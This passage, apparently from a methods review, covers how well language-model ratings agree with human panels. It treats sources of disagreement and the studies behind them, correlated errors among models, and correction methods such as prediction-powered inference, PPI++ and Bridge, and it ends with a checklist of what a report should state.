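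| Clumped scores | Hides differences between items | Count the different scores |
| Prompt fit | Makes one model misread the scale or ignore the format | Try several prompts chosen in advance |
| Different judgement | Puts the items in a different order | See what remains after the other checks |

Only extreme instability in a model's ratings could explain the whole gap. Instability multiplies a correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so lowering 0.90 to 0.30 would take a reliability of 0.11. A single run of Grok in the attractiveness study had a reliability of 0.32, and even that would only lower 0.90 to 0.51.

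Clumping, where a model gives many items the same score, also has to be extreme to lower the correlation much. A model that correctly sorts items into two equal groups can still reach a correlation of 0.87. But if it gives 57 of 60 clips the same score and correctly singles out only the three saddest, the correlation can fall to 0.38.

Refusals vary between models and even between services offering the same model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked 33 models to rate 70 social media comments, many of them hateful. Most models refused none, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused eight. Kimi K2.5 refused five through its developer's service but none through another company's.

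How well a prompt suits a model can matter as much as the choice of model. For example, Gemini agreed much less with shoppers when it was not given demographic profiles. A researcher who tests ten models with one prompt may be measuring which models suit that prompt.

### Separating the model from the setup

The best way to separate these causes is to vary the model and the setup independently. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, did this with transcripts of 189 research interviews. Before the interview, each participant filled in the PHQ-8 questionnaire, which asks how often they experienced eight symptoms of depression in the previous two weeks. Scores range from 0 to 24, and 10 or more counts as a positive screen.

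Eleven open models estimated each participant's score from the transcript. Lin made 880 AI raters by combining each model with five wordings of the task, two versions of the transcript, several answer formats and different ways of turning the answers into a score. Lin compared the raters' scores with the participants' own questionnaires, so the study doesn't show how closely the raters would match a panel of clinicians.

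Lin measured how well each rater ordered people using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the rater gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with a positive screen than to a randomly chosen person without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The 880 raters' AUCs ranged from 0.34, which is worse than guessing, to 0.88.

Lin then analysed the variation in 330 raters' total scores, each the sum of eight symptom ratings. The choice of model explained 30.0 per cent of the variation, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5 per cent. Another 15.8 per cent arose because changing the answer format affected some models differently from others.

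The 30.0 per cent reflects differences in the models' average scores, which do not affect a correlation. The 8.1 per cent is more relevant to the order of the participants, because it came from models scoring particular people differently relative to one another. It is nearly as large as the share from stable differences between people, so the order was not reliable either.

Differences in the models' average ratings greatly affected decisions, even when their AUCs were similar. Typical setups of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom had a positive screen, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

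The next table shows how many decisions changed, as a median, when Lin altered only one part of a rater. In the last column, each rater flags its highest-scoring participants, up to the number who screened positive, so differences in raters' average scores don't affect the decisions.

| What changed | Decisions changed, cut-off of 10 | Decisions changed, same number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 35% | 25% |
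| Order of the answer letters | 20% | 21% |
| Asking for one total instead of eight ratings | 24% | 15% |
| Counting only symptoms the person explicitly reports | 21% | 14% |
| Telling the model it is a psychiatrist | 7% | 8% |

The choice of model had the largest effect. Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", had almost as large an effect. Running Qwen2.5 7B as a compressed file with different software changed 21 per cent of decisions. Two papers that report results for "Qwen2.5 7B" may therefore describe quite different raters.

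Lin also tested how much calibration could help. Each trial used 40 participants' questionnaires to select the raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 and to set each selected rater's cut-off so that it flagged about the right share of people. On the remaining participants, average accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40 to 20 per cent.

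A new cut-off changes how many people a rater flags but not how it ranks them, so two calibrated raters still disagreed about one participant in five. Some corrections also did not transfer to new interviews. When Lin subtracted the average error found in the earlier interviews from the scores of 86 new participants, the median share flagged fell from 51 to 23 per cent, below the 34 per cent who had screened positive. Cut-offs chosen to flag the right share transferred better, flagging 37 per cent.

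The main findings held up in those 86 interviews, but the calibration tests were exploratory. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and gave no reasoning before they answered, so larger current models may vary less. The 30.0 per cent also depends on Lin's choice of models, which included some very small ones. When each developer's models were left out in turn, the ratio of model variation to participant variation ranged from 1.9 to 6.3.

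### Severity and order

A Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, separates how strict a rater is from how it orders the items. Sachdeva and Boudol used one to compare language models with people who had rated social media comments for hatefulness. Each comment came with ten questions, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for mass killing. For two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "neither agree nor disagree", the equation is

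$$\ln\frac{P(\text{more hateful answer})}{P(\text{less hateful answer})} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau$$

Here $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how hard it is for a comment to be rated hateful on that question, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau$ is the difficulty of the step between the two answers. A severe rater in this sense is less likely to call a given comment hateful.

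Suppose $\theta$ is 1 and both $\delta$ and $\tau$ are 0. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log odds of the more hateful answer over the other are 1, so it is about 2.7 times as likely. For a rater with a severity of −1, it is about 7.4 times as likely. The two raters could rank all the comments in the same order and still remove very different numbers of them from a website.

All nine main models in the study were less severe than the median person, so they rated comments as hateful more readily. Severity ranged from −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.18 for GPT-5.4, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

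Across all 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. More capable models tended to flag less, and among the nine main models this brought them closer to people. The confidence interval for the correlation, calculated by Fisher's method, is about 0.22 to 0.73. This is probably too narrow, because several models came from the same developer and may behave similarly.

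The order of the comments matched much better than the severity did. Sachdeva and Boudol calculated one hatefulness score for each of 5,990 comments from the people's answers and another from the nine models' answers. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.916. Each score from the models combines answers across up to nine models and ten questions, so a single model's answer to a single question would probably match less well.

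A single correction for severity would still leave errors. Compared with people, the models were especially likely to label a comment as hate speech, but less likely to label it as dehumanising a group or calling for violence. For one comment telling an immigrant to learn the language, 65 per cent of people but only two of the nine models chose an answer that counted as dehumanising. Severity also depended on the group targeted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted.

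Part of the difference between models came from the setup. Reversing the order of the questions significantly raised severity for four models, the four least capable. This is one reason a gap between strong and weak models may shrink or grow with the prompt.

### Rankings that depend on the task

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) show in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that the best model on one measure can be among the worst on another. They gave models the profiles of Americans who had answered a large political survey in 2021 and asked the models to predict each person's views on 30 policy issues. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its abstract mentions 18 models while its tables list about 30. The table below shows five of the models.

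| Model | Correlation with individual answers | Median error in share of support | Error in left–right position | Correlation with left–right position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.43 | 8.4 points | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.41 | 6.5 points | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40 | 9.7 points | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 12.7 points | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Granite 4 Tiny | 0.20 | 22.8 points | 0.78 | 0.74 |

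For the last two columns, the researchers combined each person's answers into a single left–right position, and did the same for each model's predictions. Claude was best at predicting individual answers, Gemma 2 27B tied for best at predicting public support for each policy, and Llama had the smallest error in predicting people's left–right positions.

Granite has less than half of Claude's correlation in the first column but does slightly better than Claude in the last. Combining 30 answers cancels many errors about single issues, and all the models could place people fairly well from their party alone. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on party stereotypes. Models can therefore differ widely on single answers but show almost no difference on a broader measure.

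The setup also affected the results. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same facts about 200 people in 100 different orders, its estimate of support for one abortion policy ranged from 21 to 41 per cent. The typical effect was smaller than this range suggests, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and some of the variation may be ordinary randomness in the model's answers.

The best model can also change from one set of items to the next. In *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three open models rated how pleasant the emotion was in frames from three short animated films. Students watched the same films and gave continuous ratings with a joystick. The table shows the correlations between each model's ratings and the students' average.

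| Film | LLaDA-V | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Present* | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| *Despicable Me* (excerpt) | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| *Partly Cloudy* | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

Each model comes first for one film, so someone studying a single film could have concluded that one model was best, and a study of another film would probably have contradicted that. Fisher's method would overstate the certainty of these correlations because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The frames from *The Present*, about 250 in all, therefore count as far fewer independent items.

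The models agreed with people less about how strongly the film showed a character's thoughts and intentions than about pleasantness. After the researchers shifted the ratings in time to get the best match, the average correlation with people was 0.27 for thoughts and intentions and 0.43 for pleasantness. Choosing the best shift inflates both figures slightly, by at most 0.09 for any model and film.

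### Why agreement among models is weak confirmation

In the cartoon study, the models generally agreed with one another more than with the students. One likely reason is that the students watched the film, while the models rated still frames one at a time, without sound or the preceding story, so they all lacked the same information. Sachdeva and Boudol found similarly strong agreement among models on hateful comments. Krippendorff's alpha was higher among the nine models than among people on nine of the ten questions. On the general question about hate speech, it was 0.86 for the models and 0.66 for the people.

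Language models can agree because they make the same mistakes. They learn from overlapping text, and their developers train them in similar ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this reduces the value of a group of models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had judged each pair, and Kohli counted a model's answer as an error if it differed from the majority's. The errors of two models correlated at 0.391 on average. The number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

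$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or 2.6. On three collections of such questions, the figure for models was between 2.2 and 2.5, while the corresponding figure for people was between 4.0 and 5.8.

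When all nine models gave the same answer, it matched the human majority 90.9 per cent of the time. If the models had voted independently, that figure would have been 99.99 per cent. A majority vote of the nine scored only slightly better than the best single model on the first collection (72.0 per cent against 71.8) and worse on the second (77.7 against 84.2).

Some of these shared errors may not be mistakes, because people disagree about many of the sentence pairs and several models' answers could match those of a large and reasonable minority. This matters for judging whether the models are right, but not for predicting the panel's answers, because the models' votes overlap either way.

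The same problem affects averages of ratings. Suppose five models each correlate with a panel at 0.50. If they have nothing in common beyond what each shares with the panel, they correlate with one another at 0.25, and the average of their ratings correlates with the panel at 0.79. If they instead correlate with one another at 0.90, they look far more unanimous, but their average correlates with the panel at only 0.52.

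### What a wide range supports

If correlations run from 0.3 to 0.9, researchers can report that a particular version of a model, with a particular prompt and scoring method, reached 0.9 on these items with this panel, and that another model scored much lower under the same conditions. They can't conclude how well "AI" in general agrees with people. Averaging the correlations doesn't solve this, because the average depends on which models the researchers included. Adding five small models would lower the average without changing how well the best model performs.

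A single high correlation on new items, with a setup fixed in advance, is enough to show that a model can order such items as the panel does. Claiming that no model can do the task requires a reasonable search across current models and setups, rather than one low result, and even then the claim may soon be out of date.

A higher correlation is some evidence that a model also has better judgement. A model is unlikely to reach 0.9 on new and varied items by accident, whereas a low correlation can come from simply failing to follow the prompt. More capable models also tend to show higher agreement. Among Lin's 11 models, the rank correlation between size and typical AUC was 0.82, and it was 0.77 in the new interviews.

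The first evidence against this interpretation comes from the same study. Larger models ranked people by depression more accurately, but at every size their scores tracked the severity of post-traumatic stress about as closely. Only 4 per cent of the 880 raters correlated significantly more strongly with depression than with post-traumatic stress, whether Lin used a test for dependent correlations or a paired bootstrap. The two questionnaires correlated at 0.84, which makes the conditions hard to separate. Even so, larger models may agree more closely because they detect general distress better, not because they judge depression better.

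A model can also agree less with a panel because it reads the question more carefully. One comment in Sachdeva and Boudol's study described violence against disabled people. Three quarters of the human raters, but only one of the nine models, gave an answer that counted it as a call for the deliberate killing of a large group. The researchers suspect that models take such questions more literally. The human answers may reflect how threatening the comment felt, and a website might reasonably care more about that. A model that shared that reaction would correlate better with the panel, whether or not it had read the question better.

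Agreement with a panel is the strongest evidence of good judgement when something outside the panel also supports the ratings. For example, if editors' ratings of news summaries predict which summaries readers misunderstand, a model that matches the editors more closely has probably learned something about clarity. The researcher can test this by checking whether the model's ratings also predict the misunderstandings. No such check exists for the sadness of a film clip, so a higher correlation there shows only that the model is better at predicting how that panel feels.

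## What measured agreement permits

A researcher who has found high agreement can replace the panel with the model for rating new items, or keep a smaller panel and use the model's ratings to make the panel's results more precise. Improving precision this way requires a high correlation, but a high correlation only weakly supports replacing the panel.

### Substitution and calibration

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) contrast two strategies for using simulated participants in experiments and surveys. In the heuristic strategy, researchers show that a model's results resemble people's in some cases, then use the model alone in related ones. In statistical calibration, they also collect human answers for part of the new study and use them to correct the model's errors. The same distinction applies to ratings.

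| Strategy | What it assumes | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | The model hasn't been trained on the items of interest, and its errors don't change the quantity being estimated | Exploration, such as improving questions or choosing which designs to test on people |
| Calibration | The human-rated items come from the same population as the rest, the model wasn't trained on them, and there are enough of them to estimate its errors | Firm conclusions about averages, differences between groups and similar quantities |

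The second assumption of the heuristic strategy is harder to check than the first. The model's errors must cancel out over the new items if the researcher is estimating an average, or be equally large in both groups if the researcher is estimating a difference between them. Checking either condition requires human ratings of the new items, which the researcher hoped to avoid collecting.

Even exploration can produce false leads. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that weren't significant in people.

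### A high correlation with the wrong answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether European film clips are sadder than Hollywood ones. The model rates every Hollywood clip half a point too high and every European clip half a point too low, and the test set contains equal numbers of both.

| Clips | Panel's average | Model's average | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood | 4.8 | 5.3 | +0.5 |
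| European | 5.2 | 4.7 | −0.5 |
| All | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

If the panel's item means have a standard deviation of 2 within each group, their correlation with the model's ratings is 0.97. The overall signed bias is zero and the mean absolute error is only half a point. Yet the panel rates the European clips 0.4 points sadder than the Hollywood clips, while the model rates the Hollywood clips 0.6 points sadder. Having the model rate another 10,000 clips would make its wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

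An average over a new collection can be wrong for the same reason. In a collection that is nine tenths Hollywood, the model's average bias would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5, or +0.4, although it was zero in the test.

Errors like this occur in practice. In the attractiveness study, GPT-5.3 greatly understated the gap between people's ratings of men's and women's faces. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90 per cent of items correctly, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

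Their standard is strict, and some conclusions can be sound without meeting it. If a model's bias has stayed within half a point for every type of clip tested, it could create a false difference of at most one point between two types. A difference of three points would then probably be real, provided the new clips resemble the old ones. But many social science studies look for small effects, which a model's bias can most easily hide or create.

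### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use a model's ratings without trusting them. To estimate the average sadness of a large collection of clips, a researcher would take four steps:

1. The model rates 10,100 clips drawn at random from the collection.
2. The researcher picks 100 of them at random, and a panel rates those.
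3. On these 100 clips, the model's average is 5.4 and the panel's is 4.8, so the correction is 0.6.
4. On the other 10,000 clips, the model's average is 5.3. Subtracting 0.6 gives an estimate of 4.7.

The standard error of this estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_d^2}{n} + \frac{s_m^2}{N}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences between the model and the panel on the $n$ human-rated clips, and $s_m$ is that of the model's ratings on the other $N$. If $s_d$ is 1 and $s_m$ is 2, the standard error is 0.10 and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.7 ± 0.20. If the panel's item means also have a standard deviation of 2, the 100 human-rated clips alone would give 4.8 ± 0.39.

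To compare two groups, the researcher calculates a separate correction for each. In the film example, this would subtract about 0.5 from the model's Hollywood average and add about 0.5 to its European average, which recovers the true difference apart from sampling error. A single correction for both groups would leave the false difference unchanged.

### Why correlation is the right measure here

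The basic method can do worse than using the panel's ratings alone. If the panel's and the model's ratings have equal variance, this happens when their correlation is below 0.5, because the differences between the two sets of ratings then vary more than the panel's ratings do.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by adding a weight, λ:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{h}_n - \lambda\,(\bar{m}_n - \bar{m}_N)$$

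Here $\bar{h}_n$ and $\bar{m}_n$ are the panel's and the model's averages on the human-rated items, and $\bar{m}_N$ is the model's average on the rest. A λ of 1 gives the basic method, and a λ of 0 ignores the model. With unlimited model ratings, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{s_h^2 - 2\lambda r s_h s_m + \lambda^2 s_m^2}{n}$$

where $s_h$ is the standard deviation of the panel's ratings and $r$ is their correlation with the model's. This is smallest when λ is $r s_h / s_m$, and the variance is then

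$$\frac{s_h^2}{n}\,(1 - r^2)$$

Human ratings alone would give a variance of $s_h^2/n$, so the model reduces that variance by a fraction $r^2$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of human ratings needed for a given precision by 25 per cent, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81 per cent.

Shift and compression make no difference to this result. A constant shift appears in both of the model's averages and cancels out, while a model that uses half the panel's range gets twice the weight. Some versions of the method restrict the weight, λ, to between 0 and 1, which prevents them from fully undoing compression. Of the three models in the seven-clip example, A and B had the largest errors but would be ideal because they correlate perfectly with the panel. Model C had the smallest errors but would save only about 80 per cent. Clumped scores do reduce the saving, because they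 lower the correlation.

With a limited number of model ratings, the variance falls by $r^2/(1 + n/N)$ instead. The last column shows how many human-rated items would be needed without a model to get the same precision as 100 human-rated items with a model.

| Correlation | Fall in variance, unlimited model ratings | Fall in variance, ten model-only items per human-rated item | Value of 100 human-rated items, unlimited model ratings |
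|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 8% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 23% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 45% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 74% | 526 |

### The conditions

The researcher must choose the human-rated items at random. If people rate only the clips easiest to find, the correction describes those clips and may be wrong for the rest. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with house prices. They made expensive houses more likely to be in the measured sample, and every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that ignored the predictions. Unequal chances of selection are acceptable if the researcher knows them and weights the items accordingly. Model refusals are also a problem, because the estimate then covers only the items the model rated.

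The model also mustn't have learned from the human ratings used for the correction. If it has, its errors on those items will be unusually small and the correction will be too weak. When Song and colleagues trained a prediction model partly on the same houses they used for the correction, their 90 per cent confidence intervals became far too narrow. In the worst case, the intervals for three of the four quantities they estimated contained the true value only about half the time. Researchers therefore shouldn't base the correction on items they have used to tune a prompt or choose a model.

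AI ratings may not help at all when the human sample is very small, because the researcher has to estimate λ from that sample. For normally distributed ratings, Song and colleagues cite a minimum correlation of $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 human-rated items and 0.10 for 100.

Finally, $r$ has to describe the units that the researcher samples. It is the correlation with item means if each unit is a clip with an item mean, and the much lower correlation with individual answers if each unit is one person's answer. Correlations of 0.75 and 0.44, roughly those in the attractiveness study, would save 56 and 19 per cent. The correlation also shouldn't be corrected for noise, because that noise is part of what makes the human average uncertain. The model that correlated at 0.70 with five raters, or 0.94 after correction, would save 49 per cent rather than 88.

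When estimating a difference between groups, only the correlation within each group matters. The model in the earlier example of ten bad and ten good acts would therefore not reduce the number of human ratings needed to compare the two groups, despite its high overall correlation.

Even when all these conditions hold, more model ratings can't make up for a panel drawn from the wrong population.

### How large the gains have been

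So far, gains in studies of human behaviour have mostly been small. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed treating human responses as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may be informative. According to Hullman and colleagues, the study added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, which raised the effective human sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula above, a correlation of only about 0.35 would produce a gain of that size. Another project, using two large social surveys, found gains of up to 14 per cent.

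*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a newer, more encouraging result from one setting, where using a model's predictions improved precision as much as adding nearly 50 per cent more participants would have. Such predictions may help more with ratings of texts than with experiments. In *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), Hullman explains that people's behaviour in experiments is often noisier than the labels they give to texts.

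The costs can favour a mixed design even when the model replaces few people. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), a software guide, gives an example with a budget of 5,000 dollars, where each human answer costs 5 dollars and each prediction costs one cent. Spending the whole budget on 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.060. Surveying 30 fewer people and spending the savings on predictions lowers it to 0.043, about the same as surveying 1,900 people without predictions. But the guide uses simulated data, in which predictions correlate with answers at roughly 0.64 to 0.77. With a correlation of 0.35, the gain would be far smaller.

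### Correcting individual ratings with Bridge

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but leaves each rating as it was. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, present a method called Bridge that corrects the ratings themselves. It assumes that every answer has an underlying human score, and that the model's score depends on this and on features of the answer, such as its length:

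$$z_{\text{model}} = \beta\, z_{\text{human}} + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots$$

The researcher estimates β and the γs from items that both people and the model have rated. The equation then converts the model's score for a new item into a probability for each possible human rating.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six AI judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on two benchmarks. BigGen Bench has 2,780 answers rated from 1 to 5. They also took 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena for which users had compared two answers. With 20 to 320 human ratings and no features, Bridge predicted human ratings more accurately than the judges' raw scores did and gave more realistic probabilities. It always did at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression and was clearly better on BigGen Bench. Adding features brought smaller improvements.

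The features are more useful for finding where models and people differ. On both benchmarks, all six judges scored long answers lower than people did, after allowing for the underlying human score. On Chatbot Arena, people gave more credit for creativity, while the judges gave more for bold text.

These estimates don't reliably identify causes. When Maia Polo and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to mark down answers with headers, the estimated penalty was about three times as large for lists as for headers. Unlike prediction-powered inference, Bridge also depends on its equation being roughly right. A researcher could use both methods, first improving the AI ratings with Bridge and then correcting their average with a separate random set of human ratings.

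### What a report must state

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 252 ways of simulating human data and found that they varied substantially in how well they matched real people. A correlation without its setup is therefore hard to interpret. To let readers judge its claims, a report should state:

- whether it claims that the model matches the panel's order, values or spread of opinion, or can replace people, and for what use
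- which population the panel represents, how people joined, how many took part and why any were excluded
- the number of ratings per item, their reliability and the correlation ceiling
- where the items came from, how the researcher chose them, and whether the model could have seen them or their ratings
- the exact model version, prompt, scale, settings and number of runs, and how the output became a number
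- how many items the model refused, and how the panel rated them
- how many models and prompts the researcher tried, and which choices came before seeing the human ratings
- the uncorrected correlation with its confidence interval, and whether it uses individual ratings, item means or broader averages
- the signed bias and mean absolute error, overall and for each type of item
- how well one more person would have matched the same panel
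- for estimates that combine human and model ratings, how the researcher selected the human-rated items, and the result from those ratings alone
- where to find the individual ratings
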